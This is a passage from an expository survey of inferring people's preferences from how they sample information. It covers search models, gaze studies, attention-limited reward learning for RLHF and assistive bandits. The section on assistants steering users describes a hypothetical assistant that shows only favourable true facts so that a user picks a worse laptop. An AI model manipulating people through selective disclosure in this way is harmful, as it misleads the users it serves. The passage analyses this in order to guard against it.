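Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, $h$ is the true disease, and $c(\lambda_t)$ is the price of the test ordered at step $t$. The observer has to infer the weights $\eta_a$, $\eta_b$ and $\eta_c$, which measure how much the decision-maker minds missing each disease, running out of time when each disease is present, and ordering each test.

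The calculation has the same form as the joint inference above. For each candidate set of weights, it uses a Boltzmann rule to compute the probability of every test ordered and every diagnosis made, given what the decision-maker should have believed at the time, and multiplies these probabilities together. The inference can also consider people who don't plan optimally, such as those who consider only the next test or always order the test that reduces their uncertainty most. As in simple choices between two options, the rationality parameter can offset the overall size of the weights, so an optimal planner's behaviour reveals only their relative sizes.

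Jarrett and van der Schaar tried this only on simulated decision-makers. In one case, a doctor checking patients before surgery cared three times as much about missing a complication as about a false alarm, and 300 episodes were enough to recover roughly those weights. In another, a hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The weights inferred for it differed visibly from those inferred from 1,000 episodes at hospitals with no such bias.

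Their last example bears most directly on biased search. The simulated doctor looked only one test ahead, but the observer assumed optimal planning. The doctor required different levels of certainty before diagnosing each of two diseases, and the observer inferred that she cared more about catching one of them. Jarrett and van der Schaar don't regard this as a mistake. They call the result the doctor's *effective* preferences, meaning what she appears to prioritise regardless of how she actually thinks. This is useful for auditing a hospital, but if the goal is to help the doctor get what she wants, it confuses her habits with her preferences, which is the error joint inference is supposed to prevent.

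The method as it stands wouldn't detect favourite-sampling. It gives each test a fixed weight, so the observer can detect that a doctor likes blood tests. But a favourite-sampler likes whichever test bears on the diagnosis she currently leans towards, so her preferred test changes from patient to patient. Averaged over many patients, the habit would look mostly like noise. Since the framework accepts any rule for scoring tests, a modeller could add a bonus for tests of the leading diagnosis and estimate its size along with the weights.

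### Search patterns that a rational person could produce

The inferences so far assume that the observer knows how informative each look would be, which is rarely true in a shop. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, ask what can be learned without that knowledge. Their searcher opens boxes one at a time, pays for each, and finally takes one she has opened. Opening a box may reveal its value completely, partly or not at all, and the observer doesn't know which. Sato and Shirakawa work out which search frequencies an optimal searcher could produce under at least one assumption about how informative the boxes are.

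When all boxes have the same prospects and the same cost $c$, the answer is short. Let $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ be the probabilities that she opens each box, from the most to the least opened. They are possible exactly when they add up to at least 1 and, for every $k$,

$$v_1 + \dots + v_k \;\le\; 1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{c}{\bar{x} - (\mu - c)}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the highest value a box can have and $\mu$ is the average. For two laptops that are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, with a cost of 0.1 per look, $p$ is 0.83. The shopper has to look at one laptop and can look at up to 1.83 on average. Someone who always looks at A and looks at B one time in ten satisfies this, and so does someone who treats the two alike.

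Lopsided search is therefore no evidence of bias when the observer doesn't know what each look would have revealed. Sato and Shirakawa show that one assumption about how informative the boxes are can explain every possible search pattern. Under that assumption, all boxes are equally worth opening, so the searcher can open them in any order, including one that favours her favourite. The card game avoids this problem because everyone can calculate what a hidden card might show.

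Search frequencies put an upper limit on the cost of looking, but never a lower limit above zero. If a shopper always looks at A and looks at B 90% of the time, the cost can't be more than about 0.056, because so much searching would not be worthwhile at a higher cost. A shopper who looks at very little may have a high cost of looking, or may know that the descriptions are useless.

Her purchases narrow the possibilities further. In the same example with a cost of 0.1, a shopper who always looks at A and sometimes at B must buy B at least one in every six times she looks at it, because each look costs 0.1 and can improve her result by at most 0.6. A shopper who often looks at B and never buys it is either not searching optimally or has another reason to look, such as curiosity.

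These results don't carry over directly to the card game or the earlier two-option example, because in both cases people can choose something they haven't looked at. Sato and Shirakawa rule this out, and they also assume that looking at one option reveals nothing about another. Their model therefore doesn't cover a person who rejects options because she declined to look at them, or who looks at her favourite a second time.

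### What a record of gaze leaves out

Eye trackers provide the most detailed records of search, but looking at an option doesn't necessarily mean preferring it. Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024), in *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, gave two monkeys a choice between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of receiving them. Two bars represented each drink, one for each attribute. A bar's colour determined whether a taller bar meant more or less of the attribute.

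The monkeys chose less accurately when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, used opposite codes. Their accuracy didn't drop when the sweetness and probability bars of a single drink used opposite codes. This suggests that, at least some of the time, they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability instead of first working out what each drink was worth. Their eye movements fit this pattern, going between the same kind of bar on different drinks more often than between the two bars of one drink. A monkey that looks at drink B's sweetness may therefore be judging drink A's by comparison, in which case an observer who counted the look as interest in B would be misreading it.

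The design of a task can also cause the gaze data to include the choice itself. The monkeys had to look at a drink to select it, so Perkins and colleagues removed the last look from every trial. An observer who included that look would find that the monkeys looked at what they chose, but the task required them to do so.

After that and a similar correction for the start of each trial, 25% of one monkey's trials and 41% of the other's contained no looks. The monkeys may still have seen the bars out of the corner of an eye on those trials, because the drinks appeared around the point where they had just been looking. An observer can test this by checking whether the monkeys' choices on such trials still depended on the drink they didn't choose. The same check would be worthwhile before assuming that a shopper knew nothing about a laptop she never clicked on, since she may have read its price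 and weight in the list of results.

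## Correcting for limited attention in ratings of chatbot answers

Like the laptop shopper, people who rate chatbot answers choose what information to sample. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and says which is better, but she doesn't have to read either answer to the end. She chooses where to start, how closely to read, whether to go back to an answer and when to stop. Developers who train a chatbot on her ratings are therefore inferring her preferences from judgments based on partial reading.

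de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read. They gave 300 people pairs of answers in blurred text that became legible only under the mouse pointer. Raters paused on about 55% of the words in the answers. Even a careful reader passes quickly over words like "the", so 100% would be too much to expect, but raters skipped the most words near the ends of answers. A rater who stops halfway can't know whether the second half contains a mistake.

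### The Bradley–Terry model and a model with attention

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first collect comparisons. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices. Finally they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model but connects choices to rewards in the same way, through the Bradley–Terry model:

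$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with the rationality parameter set to 1. It makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the reward gap, so a developer who uses it concludes that two answers are equally good if raters split evenly between them.

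Wenqian Xing, in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a different formula for the log-odds $\ell$:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

The true gap $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would see if she took in everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$, which can't be negative, measures how much attention she pays to that difference. The default $\eta$ is her tendency to pick one answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can vary between comparisons.

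The formula is loosely based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the cost. In the theory, $\beta$ is one divided by the cost of information, so it is low when a difference takes a lot of work to check. Xing states that the theory motivates the formula but doesn't imply it in general.

As an example of a low $\beta$, suppose one of two answers has a serious error near its end. Raters who reach the error choose the other answer 95% of the time, and raters who don't reach it choose at random. If 40% of raters reach it, raters overall choose the better answer 68% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 0.75, compared with 2.94 among those who saw the error. A developer using Bradley–Terry would infer a gap between the answers about a quarter of its real size.

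### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Raters may split almost evenly because the answers are about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or because one is much better in a way that raters seldom notice, which is "hard because hidden". With no default, a gap of 0.2 at full attention ($\beta = 1$) and a gap of 4 at $\beta = 0.05$ both give log-odds of 0.2, so the better answer wins 55% of the time in either case.

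One of Xing's lower bounds implies that any method needs at least 82 such choices to identify the better answer with at most a 5% risk of error, even if the size of the gap is known in advance. The bound applies in both cases, but closer reading would help only in the second, where a single choice would be right 98% of the time if raters gave the hidden difference their full attention.

The hidden case is more worrying for a developer. Raters may choose a fluent but subtly misleading answer as often as an honest one, and a reward model trained on their choices would score the two about equally.

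### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

If every comparison received the same attention, the fitted rewards would all be too large or too small by the same factor, but their order would be correct. When attention varies, the order can be wrong, as in Xing's example. Three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and the log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, for some small positive $\varepsilon$. This could happen if A were long and raters skimmed it, while B and C were short enough to read properly.

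Most raters pick the better answer in every pair. But no set of scores fits these log-odds exactly, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and $\varepsilon$ is not $6\varepsilon$. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model therefore produces a compromise. When the log-odds are small and raters see each pair equally often, the fit is approximately a least-squares one. If C's score is 0, A's is $x$ and B's is $y$, it minimises

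$$(x - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (x - \varepsilon)^2 + (y - 5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ to zero gives

$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon$$

The first equation gives $y = 2x - 2\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the second gives $3x = 8\varepsilon$, so $x = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, which puts B above A.

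| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Raters' log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$ |
| A over C | 2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ |
| B over C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ |

B benefits from having beaten C in a comparison where raters could easily see the difference. The discrepancy of $5\varepsilon$ is spread evenly over the three comparisons, which reverses A's narrow win over B. Xing reports that the exact solution gives the same order at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, where the majorities are 60%, 60% and 88%. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions only makes the developer more certain of the wrong order.

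The result also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair, even if the raters and answers stay the same. In the least-squares version, A ranks first if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

### What ratings alone cannot settle

A more flexible model would not solve the problem by itself. Take any rewards $v$ you like and any levels of attention. The defaults

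$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

then reproduce the raters' log-odds exactly, as substituting them into the attention formula confirms. Choice frequencies therefore can't separate reward, attention and defaults, however many ratings there are. The problem is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and reward functions, and an observer again needs an assumption from outside the data.

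If there are no defaults, the rewards must agree with the majority in every pair, although the sizes of the gaps between them are still undetermined. In the three-answer example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do rewards of 20, 1 and 0, but no rewards that put B above A fit. A developer who counted majorities would get the right ranking where the Bradley–Terry fit gets it wrong.

Training data often don't allow this, because there may be no majority to count. The dataset that de Langis and colleagues drew their pairs from had only one rater per pair. A reward model has to combine choices about different answers, and differences in attention then distort the scores.

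### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies between comparisons, real ratings should contain inconsistencies like the one in the example. Xing looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

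The test statistic is the cyclic share, the part of the variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It was 4.2% in the real votes. Chance alone produces some inconsistency, so Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them had a share at least as high as that of the real votes ($p = 0.008$).

Some inconsistency is therefore probably real, but there isn't much of it. By the same measure, the three-answer example has a cyclic share of 31%. Inconsistency at the Arena's level could still swap the ranks of two models with nearly equal scores, but it is less likely to reverse a large difference. The evidence for inconsistency depends somewhat on how ties are counted, since counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens it to $p = 0.06$.

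Limited attention isn't the only possible cause of inconsistent votes, as Xing acknowledges, because the votes pool many people and prompts. Suppose those who compared models A and B mostly asked for code, and those who compared B and C mostly asked for poems. The pooled votes could then be inconsistent even if every voter read both answers carefully. The analysis also covers only the pairs that the platform chose to show.

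A cyclic share of zero would not show that raters had been attentive, either. If they consistently favour confident answers, for example, scores that include a bonus for confidence can fit their choices perfectly.

### What response times add

Xing's second case study uses an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, in which the true gap was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the gap varied sixfold between people. At the smallest nonzero gap, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive person chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

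Response times contained information that the choices did not. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was.

Psychologists usually explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger, leading to a quicker decision, which is why *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time to estimate the strength of preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that ignoring response times reduces this model to the Bradley–Terry model.

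*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the average speed of build-up, $v$, equals the reward gap and the thresholds are at $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The choice probability and the average response time are then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \sigma(v), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

If we count a choice of $y_1$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and a choice of $y_0$ as $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, the average choice divided by the average time equals $v$. The paper proves that a learner can adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences by using both choices and times, but not by using choices alone.

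Xing suggests that response times could also distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to see. The bars don't test this, because their gaps were visible. If low attention slows the build-up of evidence, so that $v = \beta\Delta$, then our earlier close and hidden cases both have a $v$ of 0.2. The model then predicts the same choices and the same response times for both, with an average time of 0.249 in the model's units. Response times may show how strong a rater's preference was given what she noticed, but not what she would have preferred had she noticed more.

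Gaze in the bars experiment is also hard to interpret because, as with the snack choices, it is unclear whether looking led to choosing or the reverse. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in the true gap. The task was also perceptual, and Xing doesn't claim that people rate chatbot answers in the same way.

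### Filtering out inattentive users

One remedy is to work out which raters pay attention and discard the choices of the rest. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ordinary chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers. Their method takes one answer from a stronger language model and the other from a weaker one. The probability that user $j$ picks the stronger model's answer to prompt $x$ is

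$$\tfrac{1}{2} + a_j\,\big(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of people who would prefer it and $a_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who judges carefully.

If careful judges prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a fully attentive user should pick it in about 37 of 50 choices, and a user with $a_j = 0.5$ in about 31. Chance typically moves both counts by about 3 in either direction, so 50 choices give only a rough idea of a user's attentiveness. Cai and Li therefore estimate how attentiveness is distributed across all users and combine that estimate with each user's choices.

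The method needs outside information about the models. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive and face a model that gives the better answer 60% of the time, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 and face a model that always gives the better answer. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons to find out how often the stronger model gives the better answer.

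The main experiments used simulated users, whose careful choices came from a reward model and careless ones from coin flips. A language model trained on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive had a win rate against its untrained version 1 to 6 percentage points higher than one trained on everyone's choices. Filtering had no effect when both answers came from the same model, since attentive and careless users then pick each side equally often.

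Inattentive users may not choose at random. A user who always picks the longer answer will seem attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers. A careful user with unusual tastes may seem careless. The method also assumes that a user's attentiveness is the same on every prompt, which Cai and Li describe as something to improve. In the three-answer example, all the raters could share the same habits, in which case removing some raters would leave the ranking wrong.

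### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Tiffany Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust each comparison instead of each person. They ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with $D = 0.3$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.88 and one with $D = 0.7$ gets 0.12. The estimate depends on the rater's choice as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps her full weight.

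They tested this on questions designed to provoke particular biases, such as anchoring on an early number. They simulated the ratings, picking the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained with the adjusted $\beta$ gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time on the larger of their two datasets, up from 42.4% before training. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, training reduced accuracy to about 1.7%, and other fixed values did no better.

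As in the earlier two-option example, a lower fixed $\beta$ weakens a wrong conclusion but can't reverse it. If three biased choices and one correct choice concern the same pair, training ranks the pair correctly only if the correct choice has more than three times the $\beta$ of each biased one. The judging model therefore has to be accurate. For the 21 types of bias that it detected more than 85% of the time, training with the adjusted $\beta$ beat training with a fixed one by over 80 percentage points. For the four types that it detected less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

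The judge is given the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, but not a record of what the rater read. It can recognise a fallacy in the chosen answer, but if the rater missed an error in the last paragraph, the judge would have to find the error itself and guess that she had missed it. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated choices risks being paternalistic. Their test questions have correct answers, which limits this risk, but many comparisons used to train chatbots are partly a matter of taste.

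### Recording what raters look at

A record of what a rater read can show more directly that she missed a difference between two answers. If an answer's only error is in its last paragraph and she never got there, her choice doesn't show how much she minds the error. A developer could exclude the choice or ask her to read on.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected such records from 59 online workers, tracking their mouse movements and using their webcams to track their gaze. Workers paid most attention to the early parts of answers, and some barely read them. In side-by-side comparisons, reward models that used only the text predicted 55% of workers' preferences, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the mouse and gaze records predicted 64%. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, partly because people have to scroll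 through long answers.

The 64% may be slightly optimistic because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all of their data before splitting it to test the predictions.

A model can predict raters' choices without correcting the mistakes in them. If raters reread the answer they favour and then choose it, the model can predict their choices from the rereading and reproduce any mistake that selective reading caused. Chang and colleagues trained eight language models on the predicted preferences and nearly tripled the improvement in answer quality, as scored by a language model. This is good evidence that the reading records are useful, but it doesn't show that they removed a sampling bias.

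Gaze can also reflect a decision that the rater has already made. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked 30 people comparing AI-generated images. Gaze predicted 68% of their choices, but it shifted towards the chosen image about a second before the decision, when they may already have been settling on that image.

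### Whether raters sample their favourite

None of these studies measured favourite-sampling in people rating chatbot answers. The closest evidence comes from de Langis and colleagues. Their raters went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. Raters also skipped more words in rejected answers than in chosen ones, with averages of 21.7 and 15.6.

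Favourite-sampling would produce this pattern, but the study didn't record which answer raters favoured before they went back. Some may have been undecided and chosen an answer because of what they found when they reread it. Skipping the rest of a bad answer can also be sensible, since a rater who has found a fatal error may have nothing more to learn from it, but nobody calculated what an optimal sampler would have read.

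Other eye-tracking studies tell us even less about this bias:

- Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked 24 people and found that they spent *longer* per word on rejected answers. But each answer appeared on its own screen, and "rejected" referred to labels from the original dataset, not to the reader's own choice.
- He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, had 38 students read pairs of short texts one after the other. Eye movements helped to predict judgements of quality, but the students couldn't move freely between the texts while their gaze was being recorded.

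A better test would use mirrored goals, as the card game did. Raters would read both answers once, say which one they were inclined to pick, and then reread as much of either as they wanted before deciding. Half would be told to pick the better answer and half the worse one. Raters who sample whichever option they are inclined to pick would reread the answer they thought better under the first instruction and the one they thought worse under the second. The experimenter could also plant an error near the end of one answer to see how often raters missed it because they were rereading the other.

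## Assisting a person who is still gathering information

An observer can learn only from what a person happens to look at, but an assistant can also act. It can do what it estimates the person wants, wait and keep watching, ask her a question, or show her something she hasn't looked at.

### Acting, waiting, asking and showing

In the two-option example, the favourite-sampler loses 0.2 by inspecting A, takes A whatever she finds, and expects 5.8. Now suppose she has an assistant that can see whether B has turned out well. It doesn't know whether a good B is worth 7 to her, the true value, or only 3, and it gives each a probability of one half.

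| What the assistant does | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Waits while she inspects A and chooses | 5.8 |
| Chooses for her | 6 |
| Asks what a good B is worth to her, then chooses | 6.5, minus the cost of answering |
| Shows her B for free, then lets her choose | 6.5 |

If the assistant shows her B, she takes it when it is good and gets 7, and otherwise takes A, which averages 6. If she still inspects A out of habit, she ends up with 6.3. Noise in her choices makes little difference to the benefit. At $\beta = 1$, showing her B raises her payoff from 5.59 to 6.35.

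The assistant doesn't need to know θ to do this, because the person applies her own preferences to what she sees. It does need an estimate of θ to choose for her. The assistant estimates that a good B is worth 5 on average, so it always takes A. It would take a good B over an A of unknown value only if it gave θ = 7 a probability above 0.75. An assistant that was wrongly sure that θ is 3 would also take A every time, and it would never discover the mistake because she would no longer make the choices that could reveal it.

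Asking the person works just as well if she can answer easily, but many people couldn't say what a laptop they have never used would be worth to them.

Showing her B also makes her choices more informative. For an observer with the right model, each choice shifts the log-odds towards the true θ by an average of 0.83 when she has seen only B, about five times the 0.16 when she has seen only A.

### When showing becomes steering

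Free information can't lower the expected payoff of someone who understands it and then picks the better option, but information that takes effort to absorb can. If the effort of looking at B lowers her payoff by 0.2 and she would otherwise choose at once, showing her B is worthwhile only if the probability that θ = 7 is above 0.4. If she would otherwise spend the same effort on A, getting her to look at B instead is worthwhile whenever that probability is above zero.

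The assistant also has to select what it shows carefully. Suppose A is worth 5, and B is worth 4 on average, but each of two facts raises or lowers B's value by 1.5. One fact is good and the other is bad, so B is worth 4. If the assistant shows her only the good fact and she doesn't account for how it was selected, she estimates B at 5.5, chooses it and gets 1 less than she would have from A, even though everything she saw was true. If she knew that the assistant passes on only good facts, she would infer from its silence that the second fact was bad, and she would choose A.

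A reasonable test is whether the assistant would have shown her the same page if the page had said the opposite. If so, the assistant chose what she looked at without favoring either conclusion. The test is easy to pass with two options, but with fifty laptops the assistant can't show her everything, so it has to choose pages using its estimate of what she wants. An assistant that wrongly concludes she doesn't care about silence may never show her a quiet laptop, and then nothing she chooses will correct the error.

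### The assistive multi-armed bandit

Sometimes a person can learn what an option is worth to her only by trying it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an assistant for someone in this position in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns about each only from the rewards it gives.

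In the assistive version, every round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen so far.
2. The assistant pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and what reward came out. The assistant never sees the reward.

The aim is to keep regret low. Regret is the total shortfall compared with pulling the best arm in every round, $\sum_t (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$, where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm pulled in round $t$.

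Helping someone who already knows what she wants is easy, even if she makes mistakes. If she suggests the best arm more often than any other, the assistant can simply pull the arm she has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts:

$$\sum_{i \neq j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

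Here $f_i$ is how often she suggests arm $i$ and $j^*$ is the best arm. With two arms, if she suggests the better one 80% of the time, the limit is five times the difference between them. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, even the best strategy's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same assistant can fail badly if the person is still learning. Suppose she knows that one arm always pays 0.5, but doesn't know that the other pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. She is greedy (she always suggests the arm with the best average so far), and she starts with the unknown arm. If its first pull pays nothing, which happens one time in five, she suggests the known arm next. An assistant that pulls the arm she has suggested most, and breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion, then pulls the known arm too. She gets no new evidence about the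 other arm, so she never suggests it again. In every later round, they earn 0.3 less on average than the other arm would pay.

The paper proves that this kind of failure can happen whenever a greedy learner is paired with such an assistant. This is the most useful result for biased sampling because the assistant's mistake also prevents the person from correcting her own. The laptop shopper who never reads about B is in a similar position if a shop keeps recommending what she has bought before.

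The assistant can solve this problem by exploring on her behalf, even though it never sees a reward. It could pull each arm on a fixed schedule, at ever longer intervals but without end, and otherwise pull the arm she has suggested most. Every arm then gets an unlimited number of trials, so her averages approach the true values, while the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that the average regret per round also goes to zero, provided that she suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other.

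### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

A person who follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule suggests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and a random different arm after a reward of 0. This rule works poorly when she plays alone. If one arm gives a reward of 1 80% of the time and the other 40% of the time, she keeps leaving the better arm after bad luck. In the long run, she chooses it only 75% of the time and gets an average of 0.1 less reward per round than if she always chose it.

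But the assistant can infer from her suggestions exactly what reward she received. If it pulled arm 2, the reward was 1 if she suggests arm 2 again and 0 if she suggests any other arm. The assistant can therefore reconstruct the full record of rewards and play the best possible bandit strategy instead of simply following her suggestions.

More generally, the assistant can't do well unless the person's suggestions carry enough information about which arm is best. If there are $N$ arms and the assistant pulls a wrong one with probability at most $f$, her suggestions up to that point must carry at least $(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of this information. For four arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. A skilled learner who adds randomness to her choices may communicate less than a less skilled one who reacts predictably.

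Chan and colleagues call this surprising, although the original paper on assistance games had already shown that teaching the machine can be worth some lost reward.

### Experiments with simulated learners

The experiments used four arms with 0-or-1 rewards and games of 50 rounds. The simulated people followed either win-stay-lose-shift or one of four other rules. The $\epsilon$-greedy learner picked a random arm one time in ten and otherwise picked the arm with the best average. Thompson sampling picked each arm with the probability that it was the best, given the results so far. The upper-credible-limit rule, which psychologists have used as a model of human behaviour, favoured arms that might turn out to be very good. The fourth rule, the Gittins index, is optimal for a closely related problem in which later rewards count for less.

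For each kind of learner, the researchers trained a neural network to act as the assistant, using 500,000 simulated games. They then compared the reward with and without help:

| Simulated learner | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant trained for someone who knows the best arm | Assistant trained for an $\epsilon$-greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
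| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

With the right assistant, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. An assistant that treated learners as already informed left four of the five worse off than playing alone. (The Gittins learner's loss in the first column reflects imperfect training, since the assistant could have matched her score by copying her.) The $\epsilon$-greedy assistant helped all four of the weaker learners, so a rough model of learning can sometimes be enough. But other mismatches did harm. For instance, the assistant trained for the Gittins learner raised the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret by 2.21.

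Across 12 variants of the learners, regret with assistance was lower when the first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who behaved less randomly were generally easier to help.

In another version, the assistant moved first and either pulled an arm itself or let the person pull one. The trained assistant typically began by pulling the arms evenly so that she could learn what rewards they gave. It then let her choose for a while, and finally kept pulling the arm she appeared to prefer. An assistant trained for someone who already knew the best arm skipped the opening phase. A shopping assistant could follow the same order by showing a customer several laptops, watching which ones she goes back to, and only then making recommendations. Win-stay-lose-shift was less attractive in this version because the person's choices took effect,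 so she could no longer use them purely as signals.

The experiments involved no real people, and each assistant had trained against the exact rule its learner would follow. Nobody knows the rule a particular shopper follows, and training a network in simulation doesn't provide a way to find it. The model also assumes that pulling an arm never affects the other arms' rewards or which arms are available later. The warning against treating learners as informed probably applies to people too, but the gains and losses may differ in size.

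### Inferring preferences from people who are still learning

An observer who only watches can also benefit from seeing someone learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two actions and two fruits. One action usually produces an apple and the other usually a banana, but in the extreme case each action produces either fruit with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she likes. Someone who doesn't know it may repeat an action after getting a fruit she likes and switch after getting one she doesn't. If she repeats 70% of the time after a fruit she likes and 30% of the time after one she dislikes, a single repetition after an apple multiplies the odds that she likes apples by 7/3.

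They tested the same idea in a small artificial world with four candidate reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour once a person has finished learning. A person who had finished learning therefore gave the observer no information about which was correct. The observer became almost certain of the correct one after watching a fairly consistent learner over 500 attempts. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, however, learners revealed more than people who had finished learning if choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but less if choices were consistent ($\beta = 10$).

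These benefits depend on the observer's model. In the grid, an observer who assumed that a learner was settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. The earliest attempts misled the observer most. Researchers often let people practise before recording them, and Giles and Chan see this result as a reason to do so. Getting the details of learning wrong did less harm. When the learner's rule had a parameter of 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

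For biased sampling, this suggests recording what people found as well as where they looked. A shopper who leaves a laptop's page immediately after reading about its fan noise may have been put off by the noise, and a list of visited pages would not show that.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about a person's preferences by assuming only that she eventually does well. It models the person as a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. The observer sees her actions but not her rewards.

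An observer can easily recover the best action by predicting, in each round, that it is whatever the person did in the previous round. An observer who acted on these predictions would earn the same rewards as the person, one round later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1 + f(T)$. When there are several situations, the observer copies the person's last action in each one, and the bound becomes $f(T)$ plus the number of situations.

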